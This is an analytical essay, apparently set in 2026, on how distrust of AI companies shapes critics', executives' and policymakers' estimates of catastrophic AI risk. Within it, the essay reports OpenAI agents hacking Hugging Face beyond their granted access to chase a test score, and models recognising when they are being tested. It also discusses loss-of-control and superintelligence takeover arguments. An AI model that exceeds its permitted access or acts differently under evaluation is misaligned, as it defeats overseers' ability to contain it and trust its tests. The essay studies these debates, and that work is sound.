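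The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued for an earlier version of the second view in two essays. In one, *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that evolution hasn't given it a drive to survive. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in pursuit of a test score, which required no such drive. Their behaviour is evidence that AI can cause harm without a will to harm, but not that such harm could reach the scale of extinction. Defenders of the second view can also blame poor security. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, leaves open whether the year's AI hacks came from uncontrollable technology or old-fashioned negligence.

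In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen wrote that if AI is slowed, people will die whom the technology could have saved. Amodei's story about his father makes much the same point. Both men think delay does harm, but they disagree about what benefits it brings.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about six million more deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. On these rough assumptions, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point. People who hold the second view therefore need to show that the risk is close to zero, or that slowing down would hardly reduce it, as well as pointing to the deaths a delay would cause.

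### Rival firms and equally informed colleagues

The second view also includes suspicion of the firms that issue warnings. Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear the technology, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules. Both terms refer to supporters of Prohibition. Çelebi (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams “doomsday” AI narratives* that Huang similarly suggested that technology leaders who call for heavy regulation act from self-interest. By September he was linking AI fears to an effort to drum up cybersecurity business, according to the headline of Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

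The same suspicion applies to Huang, who sells more chips if AI grows faster and under fewer restrictions. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. According to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, Nvidia formed a coalition with the security company CrowdStrike and others after the Hugging Face incident to develop AI safety and cybersecurity tools. This fits Huang's belief that investment makes AI safer, but it also means his own company could gain if customers worry about rogue agents.

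Huang's claim that fear drives away investment is hard to test. Axios reports that Anthropic's share offering could value the company at $2 trillion, so its warnings have evidently not driven investors away. Investment might still have been higher without the warnings, or more of it might have gone into making AI safe.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doesn't fit neatly into either camp. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He evidently accepts that a model can be risky enough to hold back. But his position requires more trust in firms than Amodei's, because it lets each company decide when to wait.

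Self-interest might explain why a chief executive sounds the alarm, but it is a poorer explanation for the views of more than a thousand employees, including Meta AI's chief scientist, Yann LeCun. Expertise does not settle the matter either, since LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%.

The second view's best reply is that knowing how to build AI doesn't qualify anyone to forecast extinction. Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, makes this argument in response to Hubinger in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. He says that most non-technical people will treat an alignment scientist's "10%" as an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one. Axios similarly notes that people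 inside a laboratory can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a risk they would never accept from an aircraft.

This is a good reason to distrust the precision of Hubinger's number, but it doesn't support a low one. Andreessen has put the risk at zero, and that estimate isn't based on a record of successful predictions either.

### Optimism about technology can raise or lower the rating

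Amodei rates AI as more dangerous than Huang does, partly because he expects it to have larger effects, both good and bad. Huang and LeCun both welcome AI, but Huang doubts that anyone can build a godlike machine, and LeCun doubts that language models will reach even human-level intelligence. Believing that technology is good is therefore different from believing that it will soon be extremely powerful. A survey that measured only whether people expect technology to make life better would put all three men in the same category.

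Each side also distrusts some firms. Amodei thinks AI is more dangerous because he fears that competition makes companies careless. Huang suspects that rivals want regulation for their own benefit, so he has a reason to discount their warnings.

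## Two views among critics who distrust the firms

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think AI companies mislead the public about what their products can do, and they treat extinction by AI as a fantasy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, think the same companies are on course to kill everyone. Neither pair would leave the firms to police themselves. To see how much distrust contributes to each pair's view of the risk, one has to separate their claims about the technology from their claims about the firms. One can do this by asking which claims would still hold if the firms were competent and put safety before profit.

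### Catastrophe as a sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, named the first view in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product's power but calls the result terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's mockery of Meta's "mind-control ray", the supposed power to make people buy things, which Mark Zuckerberg advertises to investors. A critic who warns that Facebook controls minds repeats that sales pitch. Vice applied the term criti-hype to fears that AI will launch nuclear missiles or turn people into paperclips.

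Vinsel mainly argues that critics should check whether a product works before they warn of its effects. If the seller were honest, critics could safely repeat the seller's claims, and most of his complaint would disappear. His criticism of academics, who can win grants and attention by studying frightening technologies, would remain.

Warnings about AI have helped the firms that sell it at least once. In February 2023, Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in human-level AI and helping DeepMind, now part of Google, get funding, although Yudkowsky had wanted the opposite. A warning can therefore advertise AI unintentionally, but this doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

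Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), begin with a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which participants gave their p(doom), with answers ranging from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call this talk "a ruse" that makes the builders look almost godlike and distracts from harm that people already suffer. They call "AI" a marketing term because it lumps together unrelated products and makes each seem cleverer than it is. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that "doomers" and "boosters" both take powerful AI to be imminent and inevitable, and differ only over whether it will kill us or solve our problems.

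Bender and Hanna accept that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but think it matters more that they can use it to sell the product. Proof that a developer's worry is sincere would therefore weaken their argument only slightly.

Their examples of present harm include wrongful arrests and fake pornography. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because a face-recognition search had wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a thief on a surveillance video. Three years later, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours after a similar error. She was eight months pregnant, and the person in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Teenagers have used "undressing" apps to make fake pornography of their classmates. Police forces and app sellers are to blame for much of this harm, so it would continue even if OpenAI and Anthropic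 did nothing wrong.

The claim that extinction talk draws attention away from such cases is harder to support. Eye magazine quotes Bender and Hanna as saying that people worried about humanity's future ought to be working to decarbonise the economy, and that the industry is instead building ever more energy-hungry models. That may show misplaced priorities, but it doesn't show that the same people would have worked on climate change if nobody had mentioned rogue AI. By Bender's own later count, the Senate devoted only one of its nine AI forums entirely to catastrophic risk. An experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that stories about existential risk didn't reduce ordinary readers' concern about immediate harms.

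The charge of regulatory capture dates from the same period. Altman gave critics grounds for it in May 2023, when he told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. The charge fits licensing better than it fits the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would end the leading companies' main line of research and so is unlikely to protect their market share.

Bender and Hanna rate catastrophic risk as low mainly because of their view of the technology, so their rating would probably not change even if they trusted the firms completely. Bender describes a language model as a system for working out which pieces of words tend to go together. It produces text that looks like something a person might say, and readers imagine a mind behind it because the language they have met before has always come from one. On this view, even an honest company selling such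 a machine would have no way to reach superintelligence. Bender and Hanna use their distrust of the firms to explain why other people believe in the danger.

### Gebru's objection to machines that do everything

Timnit Gebru came to similar conclusions after working at Google, where she co-led the ethical AI team until December 2020. Her job there ended in a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models that she had written with Bender and others. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna directs research.

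Some of her best-known evidence doesn't depend on anyone's motives. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that judge a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A well-meaning company could have sold those programs without noticing the fault.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race for human-level AI to a set of utopian ideologies with roots in eugenics. They think those ideologies inspire both the people who promise paradise and the people who fear extinction. Besides this argument about the builders, they make an engineering argument that nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything because, unlike a bridge or a translation program, it has no normal conditions of use under which to test it.

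That objection would apply to a trustworthy firm as well. Gebru is also closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than either side's language suggests, since all three conclude that nobody should be trying to build such a system. She objects because it can't be shown to be safe for the people it affects now, not because she infers that it would become powerful enough to kill everyone.

### Why a powerful technology might spread slowly

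Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are often grouped with Bender and Hanna as sceptics, but their argument is different. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they grant that AI could transform the economy as electricity did. They expect this to take decades, because a new method must first become a useful product, and then people and organisations must rearrange their work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of production, which took about 40 years.

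Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program hospitals used for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to runaway machines. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. They reply that nobody would give such a system control of anything important until it had proved reliable in lesser jobs, where a machine that interpreted instructions so literally would soon fail. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a very capable system can do little damage if people limit what it can access, check its work and keep the means to shut it down.

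Narayanan and Kapoor's position would change very little if they trusted the firms completely. They already expect firms to cut corners, and rely on customers, courts and regulators to punish those that do. They also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies, because that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' security. This version of the capture argument holds even if the companies mean well.

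Recent events cast doubt on two steps in their argument. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using access that nobody had granted. No customer had yet adopted them. Slow adoption offers no protection against a system that does harm inside the laboratory or escapes from it. The other step, that a dangerous system would fail in lesser jobs first, depends on the system behaving the same way when people are checking. Jacob Coxon, who was a researcher at Anthropic until September, told Axios that models now know when they are being tested, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Neither point shows that a catastrophe is likely. The July attack did little damage, and outsiders discovered it.

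### Why Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't trust anyone

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an artificial superintelligence made with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone, even if its builder were careful.

Some of these critics start from how developers build modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than writing the behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals the resulting system has. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow such a system rather than craft it.

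Next, they argue that training for a goal doesn't reliably produce a mind that wants it. They compare this to evolution, which "trained" humans to seek energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness. Once humans had the skill, they invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but provides no energy. A superintelligence might likewise satisfy preferences that had matched its makers' wishes only under training conditions. It could harm people without hating them if it wanted something else and found that they were in the way or made of useful material.

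The last step is that humanity gets one attempt. Researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower them, and must then hope the methods work on the first system that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't retrieve for repairs after launch.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have a low opinion of the firms. They compare the industry's safety plans to alchemy, and they single out the hope that AI systems will solve the problem of controlling their successors. But all three steps would remain even if the staff of every AI company became honest and selfless overnight. Believing that the firms put safety first wouldn't lower Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the risk, because they think nobody yet has the skill the task requires. They would trust only a developer that refuses to build a superintelligence, and they want an international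 treaty to make everyone refuse.

The argument's weakest point is its certainty. Its first step describes current practice fairly, and Anthropic's own safety researchers admit that they lack a reliable way to control a superintelligence. But although the evolution analogy shows that training can produce unintended goals, it doesn't show that training nearly always produces lethal ones. Unlike evolution, developers can also deliberately inspect and retrain their systems many times. The claim that there will be only one attempt depends on a sudden jump from systems that people can contain to one that they can't.

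### The Coxon resignation

Coxon made the firms' conduct more central. He is a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes much of the statement.

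He claimed that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power. In interviews he added that present models pose no risk of extinction, because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart humanity. He fears a model that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, and told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

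Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports him saying that many at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they thought no rival would be as responsible. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's internal Slack chat.

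Coxon had little evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had also worked there for only four months. His statement is therefore better evidence of what his colleagues believed than of how carefully Anthropic behaved. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, supported his account of those beliefs, writing that more senior employees are more concerned. Marks also said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

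If Coxon came to trust both companies fully, his forecast of superhuman systems would not change, and the technical problem that Marks describes would remain. He would no longer fear that the companies would skip safety steps, so he would have less reason to expect disaster soon. The complaint about Slack would still apply in a different form, because even an excellent company has no mandate to take such a risk on behalf of everyone else. This objection concerns the company's authority and doesn't affect the size of the risk.

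Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before he would have received them, but he still holds shares in OpenAI. He insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sound calmer in public than in private. Interia reported that some commentators were unconvinced. Gizmodo was baffled by the size of the reaction and noted that Coxon acknowledged he had revealed no secrets about what industry leaders believe.

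The reaction was out of proportion to the news. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares its more than 100 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's nearly identical complaint on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had already made people receptive. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices.

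If he is right, resentment of the industry over electricity bills helped to spread a warning about extinction. But he also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can start when a claim happens to get early attention, whether or not it is true. One viral post isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is correct, and its reach doesn't make Coxon more credible than Leike or Sharma.

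### When distrust changes the estimate

A simple calculation shows why some of these critics' risk ratings depend on the firms much more than other critics' ratings do. In this calculation, the risk is the chance that someone builds a superintelligence, multiplied by the chance that its builders then lose control of it with catastrophic results. The numbers below are invented.

| Outlook | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of disaster, careful firm | Chance of disaster, careless firm | Total risk |
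|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is almost impossible | 0.1% | 10% | 40% | 0.01% or 0.04% |
| Control is possible but difficult | 50% | 10% | 40% | 5% or 20% |
| Nobody can control it | 50% | 98% | 99% | 49% or 49.5% |

Carelessness quadruples the risk in each of the first two rows, but the increase is large in absolute terms only in the second. Bender and Hanna reject such estimates altogether, though their view of language models puts them nearest the first row. Coxon's emphasis on corner-cutting fits the second, as does Dario Amodei's argument for careful builders. Yudkowsky and Soares belong in the third. Distrust of firms can make a large difference to the estimates of people like Coxon, but hardly any to those of Bender and Hanna or Yudkowsky and Soares, who express it most fiercely.

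### What each camp answers

Coxon insists that the fear is sincere, but that answers only the crudest version of the hype argument, since Bender and Hanna allow that the sellers may be sincere. A better reply is that Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence in the 2000s, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the fear can't have begun as those companies' marketing, though they could still have found it useful later. Hanna also suggested on KQED that doomers and boosters are often the same people, and that doomers aren't against building AI. This is wrong about Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the research. Her example was Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario that can end in extinction. She said he works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024.

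Bender and Hanna (2026) give the fullest opposing reply in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a podcast episode recorded in May about a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. She said that nuclear weapons exist and everyone understands that people decide whether to use them, whereas talk of rogue AI blames an imaginary being and excuses its makers. Hanna added that the important question is which critical systems people connect the software to.

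This argument is strong on responsibility but weaker on risk. A company can be fully to blame for a machine it can't control, as it would be for a chemical leak. Yudkowsky and Soares don't excuse the builders either, and they want governments to stop them.

On the same panel, the physicist Max Tegmark had used the example of a zoo, where the cleverest species is outside the cages, to argue that intelligence lets one species dominate others. Hanna replied that dominance doesn't come from intelligence, and Bender pointed out that viruses and bacteria can kill us too. Bender's examples undermine the idea that only a superior mind is dangerous, but they also suggest that AI could be deadly without any real understanding, which makes her low opinion of language models less reassuring.

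Bender described AI agents as text machines connected to other software so that they take "random actions" in the world. The July attack doesn't fit that description well, because the agents' actions served a goal, whether or not the agents understood what they were doing. The attack fits Hanna's point better, because OpenAI had chosen what to connect the agents to and how securely to contain them.

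### From the pause letter to September 2026

The two camps quarrelled as soon as extinction became a mainstream topic. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support. Within days, Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors rejected the letter and said the real harms came from what people and companies were already doing with automated systems.

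Some of the hostility was about whose concerns count. Hughey (2025), in *‘The AI Con’ should be required reading on AI fears*, quotes a passage from the book against "joining forces" with AI safety researchers. The passage warns that people working on racial and economic justice would have to keep defending their subject's validity to colleagues, mostly white men, who claim to speak for everyone. In October 2025, another open letter called for a ban on superintelligence, and Bender and Hanna listed it among that month's bad news on their podcast.

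The approach based on how technology spreads left more room for agreement. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Kokotajlo and some of his *AI 2027* co-authors. Both sides accepted that nobody has solved how to align AI with human intentions, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should require the companies to be more open. They still disagreed about how soon, if ever, AI would stop being a normal technology. Since neither side had based its case on the firms' motives, they could argue about pace without accusing each other of serving the industry.

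By May 2026 Bender and Hanna had not softened their position. Maréchal blamed sympathy in Washington for the extinction camp on the fallacy that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", and on political spending by effective altruists, whose movement funds much work on AI risk. That month Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab (2026).

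Other critics of the industry have attacked the hype argument. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, call it "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on. They worry about political repression and lost jobs, not extinction. They argue that dismissing AI as a con risks underestimating what it already allows companies and governments to do.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, came to favor outside intervention after Coxon's resignation. His "last straw" was hearing Anthropic employees imply that they would risk mass death for their vision, and he thinks they are "far too weird" to act reasonably. His estimate of the danger has not changed. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he still holds that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build a superintelligence, and that making language models larger won't be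 nearly enough. He calls the July experiments reckless and expects more "cyber mayhem" of the same sort.

Bender and Hanna think talk of superintelligence is hype that serves the firms by making them look powerful. Newport has come to think that the firms' staff mostly believe it, and that this belief makes them careless about lesser harms. If he trusted the firms to follow ordinary safety rules, he would see little need to intervene, since he regards the hacking as avoidable. But his rating of catastrophic risk would not change, because he bases it on what language models can do.

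That technical judgement is open to challenge. One of Newport's readers objected that AI had gone from near-total failure to complete success during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's September results only partly support this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Both scores are far above the March results, which were below 1%. This progress makes it harder to say with confidence that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", even for people who think little of the companies, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near.

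## How policymakers judge the danger and the firms

Policymakers, unlike the critics, can compel a company to change how it builds AI. But researchers know less about how officials rate catastrophic AI risk than about how the public rates it, because most surveys of officials cover regulation or everyday uses of AI.

### What surveys of officials have measured

Horowitz and Kahn (*What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, 2021) and Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025) questioned American local officials. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (*How New Issues Become Polarized*) questioned state legislators. Axios (*Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, 2026) reports an anonymous poll of Ohio lawmakers, and the Institute for Family Studies (*New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides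 Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, 2026) reports a survey of congressional aides.

Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) gives the results of a YouGov survey of British MPs, and *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the public relations consultancy Teneo, describes a later one. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed national security practitioners, most of whom work or have worked for the US government.

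| Group | Survey and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 690 US local officials | Horowitz and Kahn, published 2021 | Do you support particular uses of AI? | More support for autonomous vehicles than for autonomous surgery |
| 1,028 US local elected officials | Hatz and colleagues, spring 2022 and spring 2023 | What will AI do between 2025 and 2050? | Increase surveillance 83%, misinformation 69%, innovation 62%, the chance of great-power war 56% |
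| Same | Same | Should the government regulate AI? | Agree 64%, disagree 16% |
| 129 US state legislators | Jacobson and colleagues, late 2021 to early 2022 | Are AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, or not too difficult to address? | Major concern 73% |
| 40 Ohio legislators | Axios, March 2026 | Six questions on using and regulating AI | Most use it in their work; no clear view on how to regulate it |
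| US congressional aides | Institute for Family Studies, February 2026 | Who should regulate AI? | A mix of federal and state rules 57% |
| 108 British MPs | Appraise, June 2023 | How do you feel about AI, and do you understand its implications? | Optimistic 44%; understand 23% |
| 102 British MPs | Teneo, early 2026 | Which argument against wider use of AI would most persuade MPs? | Fraud and abuse 31%, unpredictable harms 29%, middle-income jobs 17% |
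| 111 US national security practitioners | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, April–July 2026 | How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33% |
| Same | Same | How likely is an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050? | A quarter gave 10% or more |

Only the national security survey reports a probability of catastrophe. The surveys of elected politicians and congressional aides don't, so they can't show whether a typical legislator puts the risk near 1% or near 20%. None of the surveys covers European Union officials.

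The British results come closest to the subject but don't address it directly. Teneo's "unpredictable harms" argument was that AI is developing faster than the rules meant to control it and may do large-scale or irreversible harm. But MPs were choosing the argument they thought would persuade MPs, so a member who considered runaway AI absurd could have picked it because colleagues seemed worried. The 2023 survey asked MPs for their own views. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that 45% thought AI was developing too fast and 22% disagreed. In introducing AI, 60% put safety first and 14% put innovation and growth first.

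Support for regulation is a poor guide to how much danger an official sees. Hatz and colleagues asked the same questions about six months before and six months after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulation rose, especially among Republicans, but expectations of what AI would do showed no statistically significant change. The two parties also differed much more over policies than over AI's likely effects.

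Jacobson and colleagues came closest to measuring trust in firms. They asked state legislators to rank seven groups, including academics, companies and the media, by how important it is to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Yet Republicans were only slightly less worried about AI's social and ethical risks, which 70% of them called a major concern, compared with 76% of Democrats. This is weak evidence, because a legislator can listen to a company without believing it, and only about 2% of the 7,355 legislators invited took part.

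### Probabilities from the national security world

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and offered each $150 to complete a questionnaire. They acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the survey.

The typical respondent saw a one-in-three chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Apollo Research, which studies loss of control over AI, notes that policymakers don't share an understanding of the term, so some of this spread may come from different definitions. Most respondents gave a global catastrophe by 2050 less than a 10% chance, even though that question covered a longer period, so many must think that AI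 could escape human control without causing one.

The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, so the typical respondent thought it probably wouldn't. Tkeshelashvili overstated this result at the survey's launch. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes her as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen.

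The researchers also asked respondents how much risk of catastrophe they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes this limit as their tolerance for continuing to pursue global AI leadership. Of those who also estimated the actual risk, 61% put it at or above their limit. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them gave catastrophe a single-digit probability that still met or exceeded their limit. An official may therefore sound alarmed because they tolerate little risk, even if they don't think the risk is high.

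Written answers to the survey show that distrust of firms affected judgements in different ways. Some respondents complained that AI companies promise everything while their models "fail drastically" in national security work. Such failures are a reason to doubt that superintelligence is near, but also to fear accidents if the armed forces rely on the models anyway. On nuclear weapons, respondents feared an accidental outcome most. Other respondents thought the government was underestimating how fast AI was improving. The survey closed on 15 July, before the attack on Hugging Face became public.

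### Politicians who fear both the technology and its owners

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, published an article in the Wall Street Journal in April 2026 under a headline calling AI a threat to everything Americans hold dear. The subheading, as reproduced in Currier (2026), lists jobs, equality, connection and democracy before adding "and maybe the human race". Editors usually write headlines, but listing extinction last fits Sanders's wider case, in which it is one danger among several. He complains that the firms serve their owners, and his article cites a poll in which only 5% of Americans thought that people and organisations representing their interests were leading AI development. In December 2025, when he called for a halt to new data centres, he said the benefits of AI should go to everyone, not just the richest 1%.

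Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, asked at a Senate hearing in May 2023 whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. He had doubts about creating a new regulator because he thought companies usually capture the agencies that regulate them, and he suggested letting people sue the AI companies instead. He later introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Apollo Research notes that the bill refers explicitly to loss of control.

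Steve Bannon, a podcast host and political ally of Donald Trump, is not an official but worked in the White House for several months in 2017. In 2025 he complained that there were more restrictions on opening a nail salon than on "the most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind". He calls the power of Silicon Valley's leaders "techno-feudalism". He and people across the political spectrum signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

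Sanders, Hawley and Bannon disagree about most of American politics, and their objections to the firms also differ somewhat. Sanders and Bannon object mainly to the concentration of wealth and power, which would be a problem even if AI were perfectly safe. Hawley's fear that firms will capture their regulators relates more directly to catastrophic risk, because a captured regulator might allow the release of a dangerous model.

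### Trump and Sacks

Trump has rejected restraints on AI more clearly than he has rejected the idea that it is dangerous. In September 2026, Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI. In the remark about guardrails, he expresses trust in himself, not in the companies, and doesn't estimate the risk. Someone convinced by it could still think AI would be very dangerous under another president.

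David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, addressed the danger and the firms separately. In August 2025 he said the "Doomer narratives were wrong" because the leading companies' models were performing at similar levels and none had improved itself far beyond its rivals. This is evidence against one model pulling far ahead of the others, but several competing companies could still build systems they can't control.

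In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, that described Clark's own fear of AI. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei answered that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

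That exemption weakens the charge because it spares small rivals, but Anthropic could still gain an advantage over large competitors that found the rules harder to meet. Sacks's accusation is about Anthropic's motives for speaking about danger and doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. Hawley also worries about capture, but he concludes that the public needs stronger protection from the companies, while Sacks concludes that their warnings deserve less weight.

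### Expertise, lobbying and rivalry

Unlike members of the public, officials have to act on their rating of a danger. They risk holding back an industry that brings growth if that rating is high, and sharing the blame for a disaster if it is low.

Officials often have to make this choice with little knowledge of their own. In the surveys by Hatz and colleagues, 54% of local officials didn't feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reports that few MPs thought existing British regulators had the necessary skills or expertise. Companies hold much of the knowledge that officials lack. One of the national security practitioners warned that relying on industry claims lets companies shape policy "in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest", and Cybersecurity Dive highlights the government's inability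 to verify the leading laboratories' claims. Officials who can't test a model have to take both a company's warnings and its reassurances largely on trust.

Dependence is even greater in countries without a leading AI company. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that Britain wasn't trying to spend huge sums of public money on a frontier language model. The chair replied that the country might then have to rely on others.

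Governments also buy AI, which gives them a reason to distrust AI firms that most of the public lacks. Anthropic's contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), Republican congressman John McGuire worried at a meeting in April that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because of its own moral conclusions. An official with this worry may distrust a company for being too cautious. Other members of Congress proposed writing Anthropic's limits into law, which would mean the armed forces no longer depended on a company to set them.

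AI companies and their critics both lobby officials. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, accuses AI companies of lobbying hard to slow public awareness of extinction risk, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. His own group recruited those lawmakers to support regulation in about a year. The MP who opened a House of Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

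Rivalry with China can lead people who fear AI to want it built faster. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Among their respondents, 72% ranked hostile misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats to national security. Someone who most fears an enemy's AI may want American companies to stay ahead, even if they doubt those companies are careful. But 54% also expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, so they also have to weigh the danger of the race itself.

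Concern for economic growth, like concern about rivalry, favors lighter regulation. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) describes the White House's proposal for "minimally burdensome" federal rules that would override state laws. The administration argues that a patchwork of state rules threatens innovation and national security.

### A voluntary accord and a compulsory audit

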